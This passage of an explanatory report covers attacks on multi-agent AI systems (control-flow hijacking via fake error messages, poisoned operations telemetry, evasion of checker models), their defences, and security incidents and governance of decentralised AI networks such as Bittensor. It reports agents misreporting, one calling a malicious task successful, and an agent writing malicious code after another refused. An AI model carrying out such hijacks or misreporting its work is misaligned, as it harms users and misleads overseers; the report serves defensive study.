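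In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) distinguish between the data in such a report, which is the content the user wanted, and the metadata, such as error messages and progress updates, which the orchestrator uses to choose its next step. Both arrive as ordinary text, and a language model can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker who controls the page can therefore fill it with text that looks like a status report. The web agent passes this on, and the orchestrator mistakes it for the web agent's own account of a problem and calls another agent to solve it. If that agent runs code, it can run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

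Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking, after the programmers' term for the order in which the parts of a program run. The web agent only reports what it read, so the attacker doesn't have to get it to do anything harmful. The attack works because the orchestrator relies on its agents' reports and tries another approach when something fails, and these same behaviours make it useful.

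### Trials with three agent frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source toolkits for building groups of agents, and changed their default settings as little as possible. In the main test, the user asked the agents to look at a web page, which led them to download a file and run the program in it. The program would have opened a reverse shell to the attacker, but the researchers had altered the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt instead.

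They used two wordings of the user's request and three kinds of false error message, and ran each combination ten times. That makes 60 runs for each pairing of a model and an orchestrator. The attack succeeded in the following share of runs:

| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
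| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for malicious code, it refused 72 per cent of the time and never carried out the request. Older attacks that hide instructions in the content an agent reads succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs. The newer attack's success rate with GPT-4o in AutoGen fell to between 27 and 37 per cent when one page contained both the false report and the program.

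One agent's refusal did not always protect the group. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a warning not to run it. A third agent then ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious but told the orchestrator that its task had succeeded.

In AutoGen's Round-Robin, agents take turns in a preset order, so no orchestrator chooses the next agent. The attack still succeeded in 73 per cent of runs with GPT-4o. A preset order gives little protection if the agent that runs code has a turn and reads the other agents' reports. With only 60 runs per figure, the gap between 58 and 73 per cent is too small to show that a central orchestrator is safer.

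All four models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so these percentages should not be applied to 2026 models. There is better evidence that the mechanism still works. In later research, hijacking attacks got past defences designed to stop them, and Wiz's decoy servers recorded real attackers giving agents orders in ordinary language.

### Checks by another model

One defence, used in systems such as LlamaFirewall, is to have a second model read the messages between agents and block any call that doesn't serve the user's original request. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha et al., 2026) presents attacks that evade such checks even when advanced models do the checking.

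They blame the loose definition of what serves a request and the checker's incomplete view of what the agents are doing. If the user wants to read a page and the web agent reports an obstacle, a call to remove the obstacle does serve the request. A checker with access only to the messages may be unable to detect that the obstacle is invented. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in these systems, because an orchestrator that can try anything to finish a task is easier to mislead, while one that can't improvise will give up when it meets a real error.

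The researchers' own defence, ControlValve, generates a map of the permitted sequences of calls between agents and blocks any call that isn't on it. For each permitted call, it also generates rules that may limit the call to certain conditions.

For the summary task, the map could allow the orchestrator to call the web agent and the summarising agent but not the agent that runs code. A false report could still spoil the summary but could not start a program. If the user wants the agents to download some figures and draw a chart, the map has to include the agent that runs code. The protection then depends on the rules for that call, which are harder to get right. The map also has to be fixed before the agents read anything from outside, or an attacker could try to influence it.

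### Operations agents and false telemetry

Some companies use agents to maintain computing infrastructure. An operations agent typically responds to an alert by reading telemetry (logs, measurements such as memory use, and records of how requests travelled through the system). It then recommends a repair or carries one out, in some systems by running commands on the affected machine. An attacker who misleads such an agent can gain some of a coordinator's power without breaking into the coordinator.

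*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed how an outsider can do this with no account or inside knowledge. Applications often log failed requests together with some of what the visitor sent, because engineers need this to find faults. An attacker can therefore send requests that fail and put a false diagnosis into the logs, along with a matching repair, such as installing an older database version with a known security flaw. A large number of failures can also set off the alert that starts the agent.

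The false diagnosis gives the agent an easy way to complete its task, rather than an instruction to abandon it. In the researchers' tests, agents usually flagged conventional prompt injections as suspicious but accepted false diagnoses. The attack also evaded filters from Microsoft and Meta meant to catch malicious prompts.

The tests used two kinds of agent in AIOpsLab, a simulated operations environment, with models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In one demonstration, the attack tool sent 120 requests to a test social network, and text from these requests appeared in 29 telemetry records. The agent examined several measurements, then read the web server's logs and recommended installing software from a source the attacker had chosen. To support this recommendation, it cited the server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied.

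Such details make it harder for an engineer who approves every repair to stop the attack, because the recommendation includes accurate information about the company's own systems. Adding more operations agents might not help much either, because agents that read the same logs would all read the same false diagnosis.

The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it. An operations agent rarely needs text written by visitors to find a fault, so the defence can remove that text with little loss. Pasquini and colleagues report that it reliably blocked their attacks without affecting the agents' normal performance. The same approach would not work for an agent that summarises web pages, because the user wants it to read text written by strangers. It would probably also do little against an intruder who already controls a worker and can falsify its measurements.

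### One faulty agent in a group

Central control does better in experiments on agents' mistakes. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat group, the agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchy, an agent at the top reviews the others' work.

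The researchers took two existing systems of each kind, each with two to five agents, and made one agent in each system faulty. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or altered the messages it sent, by default changing a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents did not know about the faulty one. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging other models' answers.

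Average performance fell by 5.5 per cent in the hierarchies, 10.5 per cent in the flat groups and 23.7 per cent in the chains. The ranking was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of the same answer and can detect when one is wrong. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6 per cent, and by only 4.7 per cent in translation.

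*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked the spread of a single error more closely. The researchers planted it in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In chains, the share rose in steps as each agent passed the error to the next. In their model, repetition can also spread an error through a well-connected group. If an agent has a 30 per cent chance of adopting the error from each neighbour that holds it, the chance rises to 51 per cent with two such neighbours (1 − 0.7²) and 66 per cent with three.

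Adding checks can greatly improve a flat group or a chain of agents. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector to review and correct the messages. In the best case, this recovered 96.4 per cent of the lost performance.

The 5.5 per cent figure does not measure how a hierarchy performs with a compromised leader, because Huang and colleagues never made the agent at the top faulty. In the hierarchies, the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, and a sound agent reviewed its work. The comparison is also uneven because one of the flat groups had only two agents, so half the group was faulty, and because the six systems differed in more than how their agents were arranged.

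### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a better-controlled comparison by giving every arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests involved no attackers, so all the errors arose in ordinary work.

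| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | None |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 58% |
| Peers who debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 263% |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 285% |
| Orchestrator with some peer contact | 45.2% | 5.1 | 515% |

The independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The amplification factor is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The table therefore doesn't show that the independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes as one agent, or four times as many as a group with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3 when measured by failed tasks.

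Groups with an orchestrator and groups of peers completed almost the same share of tasks. The amplification factor did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for the other differences between arrangements. The type of task mattered far more. Compared with a single agent, groups with an orchestrator did 80.8 per cent better at financial analysis and 50.3 per cent worse at a planning game. Groups of peers did 74.5 per cent better and 41.5 per cent worse on the same tasks.

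The orchestrator did catch some mistakes that the peers missed. Agents left out necessary information in 8.3 per cent of cases with an orchestrator, 11.2 per cent among peers and 24.1 per cent when they worked independently. For accidental errors, having the work checked at all seems to matter more than whether a leader or a peer checks it.

### One target and one checkpoint

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of the benefit of a central check. Suppose each of *n* agents does a separate part of a task and makes a mistake with probability *p*, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of failure without a check is:

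1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a central hub catches a share *d* of the mistakes, the chance falls to:

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

If four agents each make a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the group fails 34.4 per cent of the time. A hub that catches three-quarters of the mistakes reduces this to 9.6 per cent.

To add attackers to the calculation, suppose one task in a hundred takes the agents to a malicious page, and the page hijacks the orchestrator 60 per cent of the time, which is near the lower end of the range for GPT-4o. The chance of failure or hijacking rises from 9.6 to about 10.2 per cent, still far below 34.4 per cent. If the owner counts only how often tasks fail or are hijacked, the orchestrator is clearly worth having.

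However, a hijacking can do more harm than a wrong answer, which may only need correcting. A hijacked orchestrator can give an attacker every file and credential its agents can reach, much as a compromised AI gateway can. At this rate, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a year would suffer 60 hijackings, which few owners would accept in return for better summaries.

Round-Robin showed that removing the orchestrator is not enough to prevent this. Keeping the agents apart would help more, because a web agent that can't influence the agent that runs code can't pass an attack on to it. But agents that never see each other's work can't correct each other, and Kim and colleagues found that this arrangement completed the fewest tasks.

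An owner can instead keep the orchestrator but have ordinary software decide which calls it may make, as ControlValve does. This is easier with one orchestrator than among peers, where the same limits have to apply to every conversation. An intruder who takes over the software can lift the limits, but breaking into it is normally harder than putting a misleading paragraph on a web page.

### Whether agents can agree without a leader

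A group with no orchestrator may have to agree on what to do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested agents on a very easy version of this problem. Each agent started with a number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on any one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one over another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short explanation, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

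Even without any hostile agents, 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3 per cent. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, against 15.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Warning the agents that some of the others might be malicious, when none were, reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

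An ordinary program could solve the version without hostile agents in one round, by having every participant send its number to the others and adopt the lowest. The failures therefore come from how the language models negotiate, not from the difficulty of the problem.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones. Valid agreement became rarer, usually because the honest agents ran out of time. They seldom settled on a wrong value. With four hostile agents, stopping required eight of the 12 votes, so if all four voted to continue, the group could not reach agreement when even one honest agent did not vote to stop. The hostile agents therefore mainly damaged availability and had less effect on integrity.

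The hostile agents had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't send the contradictory messages that make Byzantine faults hard to handle. An attacker without that limit might do more damage. But both models are small, and the difference between them suggests that the best models of 2026 would do better. Each group with hostile agents played only 25 times.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise found that agents can fail to agree even when fewer than a third are hostile, a level at which a suitable algorithm guarantees agreement. That guarantee depends on the agents following the algorithm, which a model that has only been told to cooperate may not do. A designer who wants five agents to approve an action would do better to let each agent form an opinion and have ordinary software count the votes.

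### Copies of one model

Counting agents' votes correctly adds little protection if the same text fools all of them. For example, a malicious request might fool a model 20 per cent of the time, and three agents might vote on whether to carry it out, with the majority deciding. If the agents are fooled independently, the request gets through 10.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they are copies of one model and anything that fools one fools them all, it gets through 20 per cent of the time, the same as with a single agent. The rate for real copies is probably between these two figures, because their instructions can differ and their outputs are partly random.

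Triedman and colleagues found that the same attack on MetaGPT succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with both OpenAI models tested, but at most 14 per cent of the time with Google's. Two models from one company may therefore share a weakness. The results for AutoGen showed no such pattern, so a system's owner can't assume that switching to another company's models will always help.

More capable models may not be more independent. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models give more persuasive explanations, which makes other models more likely to defer to them.

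Mixing models can reduce accuracy. In a small test by Kim and colleagues on web research, orchestrated groups with mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed groups of peers scored 2 points higher, largely because of the stronger model in each group. These tests did not involve attackers, so they don't show how much mixing models improves security.

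In Triedman and colleagues' Crew AI tests, the web attack succeeded in 43 to 62 per cent of runs when every agent used the same model, and in 17 to 30 per cent when the orchestrator used GPT-4o and the others GPT-4o-mini, or the reverse. But when the attack used a local file to try to steal personal data, it succeeded most often against one of the mixed groups, in 65 per cent of runs. Mixing models is most likely to help when several agents have to approve the same action. If the orchestrator acts on any one agent's report, an attacker only has to find the model that is easiest to fool.

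## Decentralised AI networks in operation

Since 2024 several companies have trained language models over the internet on computers with many different owners. Prime Intellect admitted only approved participants to the training of INTELLECT-1 (2024). It later let strangers' computers generate the answers from which INTELLECT-2 (2025) learned. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware take part in the training itself for Covenant-72B (2026).

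Covenant AI ran its project on Bittensor, a network that pays people for AI work in its own digital currency, TAO. Bittensor records the payments on a blockchain, a ledger that a group of computers keeps jointly. The network consists of subnets, each of which rewards one kind of work and has an owner who runs it.

People call all of these systems decentralised, but who controls what differs from one to the next:

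| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B | Bittensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Approved participants | Anyone, to generate answers | Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs | Anyone may work in a subnet, but only approved machines write to the ledger |
| Who assigns work | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI's software | Each subnet's owner |
| Who checks it | Nobody in particular, since participants had approval | Checkers using TOPLOC | A validator | Validators in each subnet |
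| Who ships the software | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI, on top of Bittensor's software | The Rao Foundation, with upgrades approved by two of three keyholders |
| Who can halt it | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | The validator's operator, or whoever halts Bittensor | The same keyholders |

Some entries for the three training runs, such as who could halt them, are inferences from how the runs worked. Over time the networks let strangers take on the role in the first row, but a company or a foundation kept the roles in the last two.

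### How strangers trained a 72-billion-parameter model

In an ordinary data centre, GPUs exchange gradients over very fast connections after every training step. Home and office connections are far too slow for this, so GPUs training over the internet must exchange less data and do so less often.

INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on up to 14 machines at once, each with eight GPUs. The machines trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about 8.3 minutes combining their results. INTELLECT-2 was larger, at 32 billion parameters, but it was trained with reinforcement learning, so the computers contributed by strangers only had to send back text.

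Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a harder case, in which strangers contributed changes to the model's weights. Each participant kept a full copy of the model. In every round, it trained that copy on its own share of the text for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then calculated how much each weight had changed and uploaded the largest changes. Everyone downloaded the changes from a selected group of participants, averaged them and applied the result, which made all the copies identical again.

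Each participant sent only 64 of the 4,096 numbers in each block. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. The participant carried most of what it had left out into the next round, so small changes that stayed in the same direction were eventually sent. With 20 participants, the exchange took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs were working about 94.5 per cent of the time.

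Covenant-72B answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a similarly sized model from 2023, scored 65.6 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models learned from different data. The results are still good evidence that a changing group of participants can train a large model, though LLaMA-2 was far behind the best models by the time Covenant-72B appeared.

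### Coping with machines that leave

The Covenant-72B training run coped well when participants left. Up to 20 participants could contribute to each round, and on average 16.9 did. An average of 24.4 were submitting work at any time, so another could usually replace one who left. Because every participant had the whole model, a departure reduced the run's computing power but did not erase any training progress.

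The training schedule assumed more participants than contributed, so Covenant AI had to extend it by 13,500 steps to get through the planned amount of text. It could do this because somebody was watching the run and had the authority to change its settings.

At least 70 identities contributed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower limit on the number of participants, since an identity on Bittensor can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also register several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 independent owners, though the hardware requirement makes such a Sybil attack expensive.

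A second open run used many more machines to train a much smaller model. *Agora* (2026), a paper from Pluralis Research, whose researchers also developed Sentinel, reports that 330 machines trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B over 40 days, joining and leaving throughout. Most were consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections. Each participant held only one stage of the model, so none ever had all the weights.

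This gives the model some confidentiality, which Covenant-72B never had or needed because Covenant AI published it for anyone to use. It also makes departures more dangerous, because if everyone who holds a stage leaves at once, the network loses that part of the model unless somebody has saved a copy. An attacker who joined under enough names to hold every stage could still put the model together.

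### Coping with participants who cheat

A participant who cheats is harder to notice than one who leaves, because the cheater keeps sending updates. Covenant AI paid its participants, so even those with no wish to damage the model had a reason to send updates without doing the work.

A program called a validator selected which participants' updates to use. It applied a participant's update to the model and measured the change in the model's error on two small samples of text, one that the participant had been told to train on and one that they had not. Honest training should reduce the error more on the assigned text, for example by 0.03 compared with 0.02 on the other text. If the figures were reversed, the participant had probably copied somebody else's update, and the validator gave it a negative score.

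Testing every update this way would take too long, so the validator tested only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking of all of them. It also ran quicker checks on everyone, such as whether their copy of the model was up to date. The system then rescaled the updates using their median size, which stopped anyone from dominating the average with a very large update like the −19 in the earlier example.

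These checks are well suited to catching lazy participants, but they would probably be less effective against a careful saboteur, because a backdoor need not raise the model's error on ordinary text. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested Sentinel against planted attackers, but Lidin and colleagues do not report a similar test of the validator.

It is also unclear how much cheating the validator faced. On average, 7.5 of the 24.4 active participants were left out of each round's update. Some were excluded because only 20 could contribute, and others because their work looked poor or copied. Lidin and colleagues do not give separate numbers for the two groups, so the run may have withstood many attempts to cheat or had hardly any.

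Companies have carried out only a few of these runs, and nearly everything known about them comes from those companies. The runs show that networks can cope with participants leaving, even at a fairly large scale. They are much weaker evidence about sabotage, because the reports would look the same whether a run defeated every attack or nobody seriously attacked it.

The design also had central points that an attacker could have targeted. The validator chose which updates counted, so whoever controlled it could have excluded honest participants and admitted hostile ones. All updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Lidin and colleagues give sensible reasons for this. Participants didn't have to connect to each other directly, and the validator could inspect updates whenever they arrived. But a fault at Cloudflare or a suspended account could have stopped the exchange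 of updates, however many participants were still online.

### The 2024 theft from Bittensor's users

Most reported attacks on these networks have targeted money. In the best documented one, thieves took TAO tokens from Bittensor's users in July 2024 without breaking into the blockchain.

The attack began on 22 May, when somebody used leaked credentials to upload a false version of Bittensor's Python package to PyPI. Manifold, a company that helped to respond, reports in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) that the attacker numbered it 6.12.2, the same as the next official release. The attacker had changed only the file that handles users' wallets. Whenever a user unlocked a key, the package sent a copy of the key to an address that differed from the Opentensor Foundation's only in its ending.

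The foundation, which was responsible for the software, tried to publish the genuine 6.12.2 later that day. PyPI already had a package with that number, so the upload should have failed with an error. Manifold suggests the foundation's staff may have missed the error because they were busy with a long blockchain upgrade. No automatic check would have caught it.

The attacker waited almost six weeks before using the keys. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline for 2 July, in Universal Time:

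- 19:06: the attacker starts emptying wallets.
- 19:26: the foundation notices an unusual volume of transfers.
- 19:41: the foundation puts the blockchain's validators behind a firewall, which stops all transactions.

By then the attacker had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. Protos' *ZachXBT cracks Railgun privacy to expose Bittensor hacker* later put the loss at $28 million from 32 holders, and a civil lawsuit in California concerns about $30.3 million. These totals may include thefts on other days, since an independent investigator mentioned "additional thefts" at the time. The defendants are two former employees and someone whose job application Bittensor had rejected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025). The court has allowed some of the claims to go ahead but has not decided whether they are true.

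The foundation said that the blockchain itself was "uncompromised and secure". This was probably correct, but it did not protect the victims. The thief signed each transfer with a genuine key, so every honest computer in the network would have accepted it, just as the cryptocurrency exchange's API server accepted a stolen token. The victims had separate wallets and passwords, but they had all installed the same package, and one set of leaked credentials was enough to replace it.

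Attackers have since repeated almost the same attack. According to *bittensor wallet*, an entry in a record of supply-chain attacks, somebody used stolen credentials to put a malicious version of Bittensor's wallet package on PyPI from 15 to 17 March 2026, a week before the LiteLLM attack. This version also tried to steal private keys. The attacker had removed some steps that help users check that a package matches its public source code.

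Other projects have had similar trouble with shared access among their members. White's *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* describes a theft from three companies that had independent owners on paper and belonged to an alliance promoting decentralised AI. The attacker took assets from 16 wallets within a day, and security researchers concluded that the same person must have had extensive access to all three companies' systems.

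Attackers can also target a network's records rather than its money. In April 2024 somebody tampered with the device records of io.net, a marketplace that rents out GPUs belonging to many people. Such a marketplace needs a list of the available machines and what they can do, and anyone who can rewrite the list can make good machines look useless or send customers to the wrong ones. Spreading the GPUs over many countries doesn't protect the list if it is kept in one place.

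As far as anyone has reported, none of these incidents involved a poisoned model. Attackers can spend stolen currency immediately, but they would find few obvious buyers for a backdoor in a second-rate language model. They may become more interested in the models if companies start to depend on them.

### Three keys

Whoever holds Bittensor's administrative keys can replace the rules that every other participant follows. Bittensor calls this power sudo, after a computer command that gives a user unlimited rights. An older page of Bittensor's documentation warned that if one key carried this power, anyone who stole it could take over the network. The page said that, as a safeguard, an attacker would have to compromise one of three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, and also control most of the seats in an elected senate.

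Bittensor's *Governance*, which describes the network as of mid-2026, says that its developers have since removed the senate's code and that there is no voting on the blockchain. The Triumvirate's three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation, and any two are enough to change the software. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, all three keyholders are employees of the foundation, which has not published their names. A second body, the Rao Foundation, runs the machines that write new entries to the blockchain.

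Requiring two keys out of three is safer than requiring one. If each key has the 5 per cent risk used in the earlier examples, the chance that a thief gets at least two in a year is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. That figure assumes the keys would be stolen independently. Three colleagues may use the same office network and brand of hardware, and they answer to the same employer. A court order to the foundation might apply to all three at once.

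The developers plan to add a second stage. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), a proposal would first need two votes from the Triumvirate. It would then wait for at least 24 hours while up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners reviewed it. If 51 per cent voted against, the proposal would fail, and if 75 per cent voted in favour, it would take effect immediately. If neither threshold were reached, it would take effect at the end of the delay.

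A thief with two keys would therefore have to wait a day while up to 32 reviewers considered the change, which at present could take effect immediately. The reviewers would have to pay attention, because their silence counts as consent. If 32 different people filled the seats, it would take 17 votes to stop a malicious change. Until somebody fills the seats, the second stage does nothing. The system was not yet in use in August 2026. Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, has published a plan to decentralise the network fully by about December 2027.

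### Covenant AI's departure

On 9 April 2026, a month after the report on Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his statement, in which he claimed that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he chose. Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI by suspending the rewards paid to its subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawing its infrastructure and selling tokens at damaging moments.

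Steeves replied the next day that he had no ability to suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales had lowered the subnets' rewards, as any holder's sale would. He put the sales at less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, but said that Dare had been removing honest criticism and had kept his role as moderator. Steeves wrote that he was not sure what the accusation about the infrastructure meant.

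Steeves did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. Bittensor's own documentation supports part of Dare's complaint by confirming that the holders of three keys at one foundation decide every upgrade, but it does not show that Steeves directs them. He had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026 but remained a core developer at the Rao Foundation.

Even if Steeves's defence is entirely true, a wealthy holder can reduce a subnet's income without an administrator's key. Bittensor divides new TAO among the subnets largely according to how much TAO people have staked in each one, so the holder only has to sell. Allocating by stake rather than by number of participants guards against false identities, but it also means that a project's funding can depend on a few large investors.

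Covenant AI was also a central point, because its subnet's participants, though independent of each other, relied on it for the task, the software and the maintenance. It could leave without consulting them, and some users complained that it had. TAO lost 15 per cent of its value within two hours. The model survived because Covenant AI had already published it, and anybody with a copy can keep using it whatever happens to Bittensor.

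Steeves said the episode would lead to subnets that run without an owner. Other projects besides Bittensor face similar arguments. Allen and colleagues observe that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised only in name, and that mainstream AI developers have not really adopted decentralised governance.

### Emergency stops

Dare objected to a power similar to the one that limited the 2024 theft. The foundation stopped Bittensor's transactions 15 minutes after it noticed something wrong. It could hardly have acted that quickly if it had needed to persuade hundreds of independent operators first.

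Closing a bridge, a service that converts TAO into a token on another blockchain, worked even faster. The thief was using it to move TAO out of reach, and the first 3,000 TAO got through. Manifold heard about the theft at 19:27 and had helped to shut the bridge by 19:31. The thief couldn't tell that it was shut and sent another 10,000 TAO, worth about $2.5 million, which stayed trapped there. Manifold admits that this was mostly luck. But the bridge's operators could act alone, and they didn't have to stop anyone's ordinary payments.

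Stopping the whole network was much more disruptive. When the foundation published its findings two days later, the network had not completed a transaction for about 35 hours. Every honest user had lost access to a working system because of a fault in a package that many had never installed.

The members of a network without a central operator can also stop it if enough of them agree. In September 2026 an attacker spent $20,199 on voting tokens for Neutron, a little-used blockchain unrelated to AI, and won a vote that gave them control of two financial applications, which lost $9.5 million. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reports that Neutron then paused, and that the validators of Cosmos Hub, a connected network, chose to halt as well. The attacker got away with only about a fifth of the money, but Cosmos Hub was offline for more than 24 hours.

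The attack on Neutron suggests that giving token holders the vote may not be enough on its own to fix Bittensor's governance. The attacker spent less than 0.25% of what the applications lost. Three employees who each hold a key could well be harder to corrupt than token holders whose votes are for sale and most of whom have stopped paying attention.

Bitcoin is at the other extreme. Allen and colleagues note that it has had no major outage for well over a decade. Nobody has a key that can pause it, which protects it from anyone who wants to shut it down but also means that a victim of theft can't ask anyone to freeze the network while the money can still be recovered.

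An emergency stop is therefore also a target, because a saboteur with a stolen key could take a whole network offline without attacking thousands of machines. The danger is greater on Bittensor, where the same two keys can pause the blockchain and rewrite its software.

Separating the power to pause the network from the power to change its software would reduce this risk. Suppose five people at different organisations each hold a key, and any two of them can pause the network, but four must agree to change its software. If each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen each year, a thief has a 2.3 per cent chance each year of being able to pause the network but only a 0.003 per cent chance of being able to change its software. The owner could also make each pause expire after a day unless a third keyholder renewed it, so that a thief with two keys could not keep the network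 offline indefinitely.

The stop should be easier to use on a training run than on a service that answers users' questions. If somebody wrongly pauses a training run, the participants lose some time and can resume from the last checkpoint. The service has nothing to resume from, and its users notice an interruption within seconds.

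## Cloud outages and peer-to-peer botnets as natural experiments

Large cloud providers sometimes shut down their own control planes by accident, which nobody would do on purpose just to find out what depends on them. These outages show which services stop and which keep running, without an attacker's actions complicating the results. Botnets provide nearly the opposite kind of evidence, because they are distributed computing systems whose coordination police and security researchers have spent years trying to destroy.

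### Machines that kept running while AWS lost control

On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lost access to DynamoDB in its Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database in which many other AWS services keep their records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory. One program drew up plans listing which servers to use, and three copies of a second program applied the plans. Each copy ran in a separate zone of the region so that losing one would not stop the updates.

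That night one of the three copies was unusually slow. While it was still applying an old plan, a second copy applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then wrote its old plan over the new one, and the second copy deleted that old plan even though it was now in use. This left DynamoDB's main entry with no addresses, and engineers had to repair it by hand because none of the copies could. Running several copies was meant to make the system more resilient, but it also made this failure possible, since a single copy would have had no other to collide with.

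Customers could reach DynamoDB again within three hours, but for much of the next day they had trouble starting new virtual machines. The system that starts them must regularly renew a short-term lease on every physical server, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When the database returned, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this backlog. The event lasted about 14.5 hours.

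Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. A training job on those machines could probably have continued if it needed none of the failed services, just as tasks in a Ray cluster continue when the cluster's central records are unavailable. But its owner would have struggled to replace a machine that broke. Suppose a job uses 500 machines, and each breaks down on average once in 500 days. In the 14 hours when launches were unreliable, the job would have had about a 44 per cent chance of losing at least one machine (1 − *e*^(−14/24) ≈ 0.44). Keeping a few spare machines running would solve this, but the owner would have to pay for them.

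Some systems that were running when the outage began failed later because they needed something renewed. In Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, credentials on some clusters expired. Redshift's automation responded by trying to replace the underlying machines, which it could not do, and the clusters became unusable. Operators did not finish restoring them until the following night. Credentials that expire quickly are less useful to a thief, but they also shorten the time a system can work without its control plane.

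Machines that keep a local copy of their last working settings can recover from an outage sooner. On 30 September 2026 an overloaded control plane at Microsoft's Azure cloud stopped supplying settings to some network gateways that were restarting. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the gateways tried to get their settings for about 30 minutes, then loaded their stored copies and reconnected more than three hours before engineers had fully repaired the control plane. But as in a network split, a machine running on stored settings may accept a password that the owner has just cancelled.

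### One bad record in every Google region

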